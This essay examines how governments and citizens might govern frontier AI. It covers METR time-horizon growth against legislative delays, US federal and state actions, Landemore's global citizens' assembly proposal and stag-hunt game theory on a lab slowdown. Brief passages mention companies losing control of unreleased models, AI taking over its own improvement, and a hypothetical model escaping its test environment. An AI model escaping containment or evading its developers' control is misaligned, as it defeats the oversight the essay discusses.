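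| Delay | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | An eight-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 0.3 | 1.2 times | about 10 hours |
| Six-month consultation | 1.7 | about 3 times | about 25 hours |
| 18-month start date | 5 | 32 times | 256 hours |

The 3.6-month doubling time is the more reliable part of this calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A change of up to 10% in the doubling time would still put the 18-month figure anywhere from about 23 to 47 times, and the trend could also stop holding.

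A model with a time horizon 32 times longer is not necessarily 32 times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The measure also favours work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

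A law does not have to predict what models can do. A rule that names one test or one level of computing power may be obsolete before it takes effect, but a rule that lets a regulator examine each new model and block dangerous ones would still work after five doublings, provided the regulator has the staff and skill to use it. The SAFE draft would go further and let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which could slow the trend that lawmakers are trying to keep up with. Hashim and colleagues add that the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The drafters chose the 18-month timeline for everything else, and Congress could shorten it.

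### The record in Washington and the states

Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. None of the eleven bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. Three senators separately proposed an AI kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill, but Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported no timetable for a vote on any of them.

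But members of Congress can write a bill quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. By early December, Trahan had revised it and there were two more bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The delay comes after drafting, when a majority has to agree and party leaders have to schedule a vote.

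The White House has acted faster but asked less of AI companies. In June, President Trump signed an order asking them to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review was voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that it gave officials no authority to stop a launch. A second order and an accord with the companies followed in September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

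On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. Since the administration can set deadlines only weeks away, it is relying on promises by choice, not because it is too slow to regulate. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had told senators that such commitments reach only as far as the companies allow, and that audits should be mandatory (ARI, 2026).

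State legislatures have gone further. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has moved more slowly, but for a time it considered blocking state laws. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden those on AI model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

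Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can already investigate and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading claims about safety. But these powers are poorly suited to models that companies are still testing in private, because consumer law mainly covers how businesses treat their customers. New legislation would matter most for these unreleased models. The September letter to senators complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of them.

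Polling on AI gives little support to the founders' complaint that voters are short-sighted. A poll for Transformer, the publication where Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. They would wait longer for any benefits AI may bring in exchange for less risk, which is the opposite of the impatience the 2012 book described. Voters give up nothing by telling a pollster this, and support may fall if a slowdown starts to cause losses of jobs or money. For now, a politician who thinks only about the next election has a reason to regulate AI.

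## Proposals for a worldwide public say over AI, and the objections

American voters can push their government to regulate AI companies, but those companies' products reach people across the world, most of whom cannot vote in the United States. Hélène Landemore, the Yale and Oxford theorist whom Gardels quotes on slow governments, wants to consult these people directly. The idea goes back at least to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), which made the case for citizens drawn by lot. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister at the time, and Sorota later wrote Noema's defence of friction.

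In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI before it transformed the economy. A month later, Landemore complained in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that their statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary. If she had several years, she would hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, then a global one. She fears there may not be that much time, so her plan starts with the fastest method, whose results slower methods can later replace.

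### From chatbots to a global assembly

The fastest method is for AI companies to have their chatbots ask users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report roughly a billion monthly users, and Landemore argues that no government has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. Within months, AI models would condense the answers into a draft "constitution", a short statement of principles that most people could accept. The draft could also show where regions disagree. For example, Western respondents might put privacy and precaution first, while many Africans and Indians might care more about development and control of their own data.

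Because each person in that consultation talks only to a machine, Landemore would follow it with live online discussions among participants, facilitated by AI. The participants would test the draft, correct the reasons that AI models had supplied for it and replace recommendations that proved unsound. She does not say how many people would take part or how organisers would choose them, so the organisers might end up relying on volunteers, as California did.

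Every country would hold national and local citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, to bring in people the online methods miss. The results would go to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore sees the United Nations as the natural body to convene the process and guarantee that companies do not end up owning what they started. She says only public authorities can provide official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results.

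Neither the drafts nor the final text would be law. Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite against violators. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and preferential deals on chips and computing power.

The comparison gives her plan only limited support. Governments themselves voted for the Universal Declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned much of it into binding law took effect only in 1976. Her plan is based on the fear that there is far less time than those 28 years. The threat of exclusion is also weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips.

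Landemore also accepts that a text based on a "massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without throwing the constitutions out. The correction was slow in the United States, where the Constitution took effect in 1789 and women won the vote nationwide in 1920.

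The AI models are a further problem. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 frontier models with respondents to the World Values Survey, which covered 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society. A draft from such models could present one culture's outlook as everyone's. Outsiders would also struggle to trace how a model had turned millions of answers into a few principles. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which might leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but she concedes that a few labs would still control all the models.

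Gardels endorsed the plan in Noema and reprinted much of it. He compared the live discussions to Engaged California. The two are only partly alike, because California's participants had a government waiting to receive their report. Gardels was also encouraged by Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's new chief global affairs officer, who had said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was a key figure in designing Engaged California.

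### What the companies have tried

Landemore addresses three chief executives by name and tells them that their own companies have already shown her plan can work. Her examples show that companies can gather opinions on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that companies will act on those opinions.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. In some areas that model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. The sample excluded people who didn't use Claude, though its average of about 510 people per country would be large enough for a respectable national poll if drawn from the whole population. In January 2026 Anthropic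 published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with input from the model and a few outside experts.

Also in 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta came closest to the live discussions she has in mind. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and two forums in 2023 and 2024 each brought together more than 1,000 people to discuss generative AI. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the 2022 forum. Yet in *Let the Public Govern AI*, the lab's associate director, Siu (2025), still complained that small groups often set the rules for AI behind closed doors, and gave Meta's internal guidelines as her example.

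The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) agrees with Landemore that a few people are deciding for everyone else, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask AI companies for the solution. He argues that AI is only one of many issues on which people deserve a real say, so he would rather ask whether AI could help make society more democratic. He sees few people working on that, which is a little unfair to vTaiwan and Engaged California. His doubt about the companies is harder to dismiss. Landemore argues that only they can reach enough people in time, and that the United Nations would take over later. Until then, the companies would run the models and hold people's answers, and her plan gives nobody the power to overrule them.

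### The stag hunt

The executives soon called for restraint themselves. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He offered independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. According to Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, Amodei also wanted antitrust exemptions so that American labs could coordinate, and a pause short enough that Chinese models would not gain an advantage. Gardels called a pause prudent but asked whether anyone could build and enforce adequate safeguards.

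Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, explain why the AI race continues even when the people running it say they want to slow down. American labs are racing each other, and the United States is racing China. The race with China is the labs' best excuse, because anyone who proposes binding rules is told that China will win if America slows down.

Landemore and Tang think both races look more like a "stag hunt" than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. They all prefer the stag, so hunters leave only if they stop trusting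 the others to stay. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Some invented payoffs show how the model works. Here is what one lab earns, depending on what its single rival does:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 3 |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down earns the lab 4*p* on average. Racing earns it 3 whatever the rival does, so slowing down is better only if *p* is above 75%. At 70%, slowing down would earn 2.8, so the lab would race even though it wants a joint slowdown and thinks its rival probably does too. If inspections raised *p* to 90%, slowing down would earn 3.6, and the lab would slow down without being threatened.

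More competitors make this harder, because cooperation fails if even one defects. If a lab thinks each of three rivals is 90% likely to slow down, and that they decide independently, it can expect only a 73% chance that all three will, which is just below the threshold.

Now suppose a lab earns 5 by racing while its rival slows down, because it takes the market or gains a decisive military advantage. Racing then earns 3 + 2*p* on average, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down at every level of trust. Even a lab certain that its rival will slow down earns 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing down, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Promises also become less credible, because a lab that means to race now gains by persuading its rival to slow down. In the stag hunt, it would earn 3 whatever its rival did and have no reason to lie.

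Inspections alone cannot solve this second version, but a penalty could. If a lab lost 2 points for racing alone, its payoff would fall back to 3 and the 75% threshold would return. Landemore's August plan includes exclusion from chips and research, which might serve as that penalty, but it is close to the coercion that she and Tang say a stag hunt does not need.

### Which payoffs are real

The executives' statements suggest that the labs, at least, would prefer a joint slowdown. Amodei (2026) has since announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so slowing down alone is evidently not ruinous for a company in a strong position. Anthropic's position is also a reason to treat the executives' statements with caution. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its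 chief executive called for a slower one. A leader gives up least in a slowdown that keeps everyone in place. Altman and Musk had more to lose from a slowdown, but they risked little by agreeing in public.

Amodei himself proposes legislative principles rather than relying on trust alone. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and they include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

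Governments' situation looks less like a stag hunt. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology (Kornbluh 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). A president who believes this is playing the version of the game in which racing alone has a payoff of 5, and he would see a China that could be trusted to slow down as a chance to pull ahead.

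Landemore and Tang reply that the lead is temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. If they are right, Trump has misjudged the payoffs. The danger also lowers the trust needed for a slowdown. If the payoff in the first table when both labs race is changed to only 1 each, because the race might end in disaster, slowing down is the better choice once trust passes 50%. Evidence that racing is dangerous could therefore help as much as evidence that rivals keep their word, and good evaluators could supply both.

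### Who could be the witness

Landemore and Tang argue that a lab cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, by engaging evaluators to judge it against limits it set itself. They propose a citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides would find credible. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of labs and national governments.

Ordinary citizens could not inspect a frontier model themselves, so they would depend on technical evaluators to find out whether a lab was keeping to its pace. But citizens could set the limits and vouch in public that the evaluators had applied them fairly.

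A global assembly would be hard to keep independent of governments. The United Nations, Landemore's choice of convener in August, is an organisation of governments. Chinese members would go home to a country without free expression, so American officials might well doubt that they had spoken freely. Washington would probably also object to the allocation of seats, because an assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. Yet adding American seats would weaken the assembly's claim to represent humanity.

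A national body avoids this problem and can have a narrower job. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would choose three AI constitutions from a pool written by labs and others, and would draft none themselves. However, a council made up only of Americans could not reassure the Chinese government.

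Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead recommends an approach modeled on arms control. A process in the UN General Assembly would design verification that works between distrustful rivals, and an authority beyond any one coalition could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This seems the more promising source of assurance. Cold War rivals accepted inspectors for their access and technical skill, without requiring them to be representative of the world's population. A global citizens' assembly has a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable than to judge whether a lab has broken the rules.

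### Information without authority

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han published a broader objection in 2025, before either of these essays. They object to the whole approach of using lottery-chosen groups to make AI democratic, which Landemore's earlier work helped to inspire. Farrell sets out part of the argument in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, drawing on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. A lottery-chosen group represents the public by resembling it, much as a map resembles a country. Like a map, the group can provide information but has no authority to act for anyone. The public never authorised the group's members to make decisions on its behalf and cannot hold them to account. The group has usually dissolved by the time people hear its recommendations, and those in power can then follow or ignore them.

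Farrell's example is OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals. OpenAI invited the public to help with questions such as when an AI system should criticise public figures, and said the results were not meant to be binding, at least for now. It did not ask who should decide when to release a new model or who should get the money.

Farrell and Han start from a different view of politics, in which democracy is a struggle between organised groups that want different things. They think it works when the losers expect another chance and so keep bargaining. Their example is the algorithm for allocating donor kidneys in the United States, which doctors, patients and donor families fought over for a decade before reaching a compromise most could accept. An assembly that meets for a few weekends leaves behind no organised groups to defend its conclusions.

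American opinion on AI supports their case. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The administration had access to these results and rejected a slowdown anyway. An assembly would produce better-considered opinions than a poll, from many more countries, but a president could still ignore them.

Landemore's best general answer is that elections do not make politicians responsive either. In Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, she argues that politicians respond mostly to the rich and educated, so majorities get what they want only by coincidence. She has also cited ancient Athens, where citizens regarded councils and juries drawn by lot as acting on behalf of everyone. But Athenian law gave those bodies power, while her global constitution would have no power of its own.

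Some of Landemore's proposals answer the objections more specifically. Referendums would let voters approve a text themselves, which would supply the authorisation that Farrell finds missing. Campaigners and governments could use a global constitution in the kind of organised conflict that he and Han describe. Landemore also developed an earlier idea with the philosopher John Tasioulas, which Democracy Without Borders published. It would have added a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replaced the board's appointed members with one. Either change would have put citizens close to decisions about releases and money.

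In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) wants any structure for governing AI to be representative, transparent and accountable. Landemore tries hard to meet the first two conditions in her August plan, but the plan leaves a gap in accountability. It gives the public no way to remove members of the global assembly or reverse its decisions, and it does not specify who would settle the wording of the questions.

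### Which decisions suit an assembly

Some of these difficulties shrink if an assembly has a limited job. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 blog post by a supporter of assemblies, argues that they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set.

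*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* is more ambitious. It proposes giving citizens a role in safety review through parallel juries that could reconvene quickly. This would reduce the delay, but the jurors would still rely on experts to tell them what a model had done.

The pace of AI development raises both kinds of question. How much danger people should accept in return for faster medical progress is a question of values, which a cross-section of humanity has a good claim to answer. Whether a particular model exceeds that level of danger is a technical question. If an assembly had decided in advance that a lab must stop training any model that escapes its test environment, a regulator could halt the training within hours of evaluators reporting an escape. The assembly could review the decision months later, but it would need the lab's internal records, which only a government could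 force the lab to hand over.
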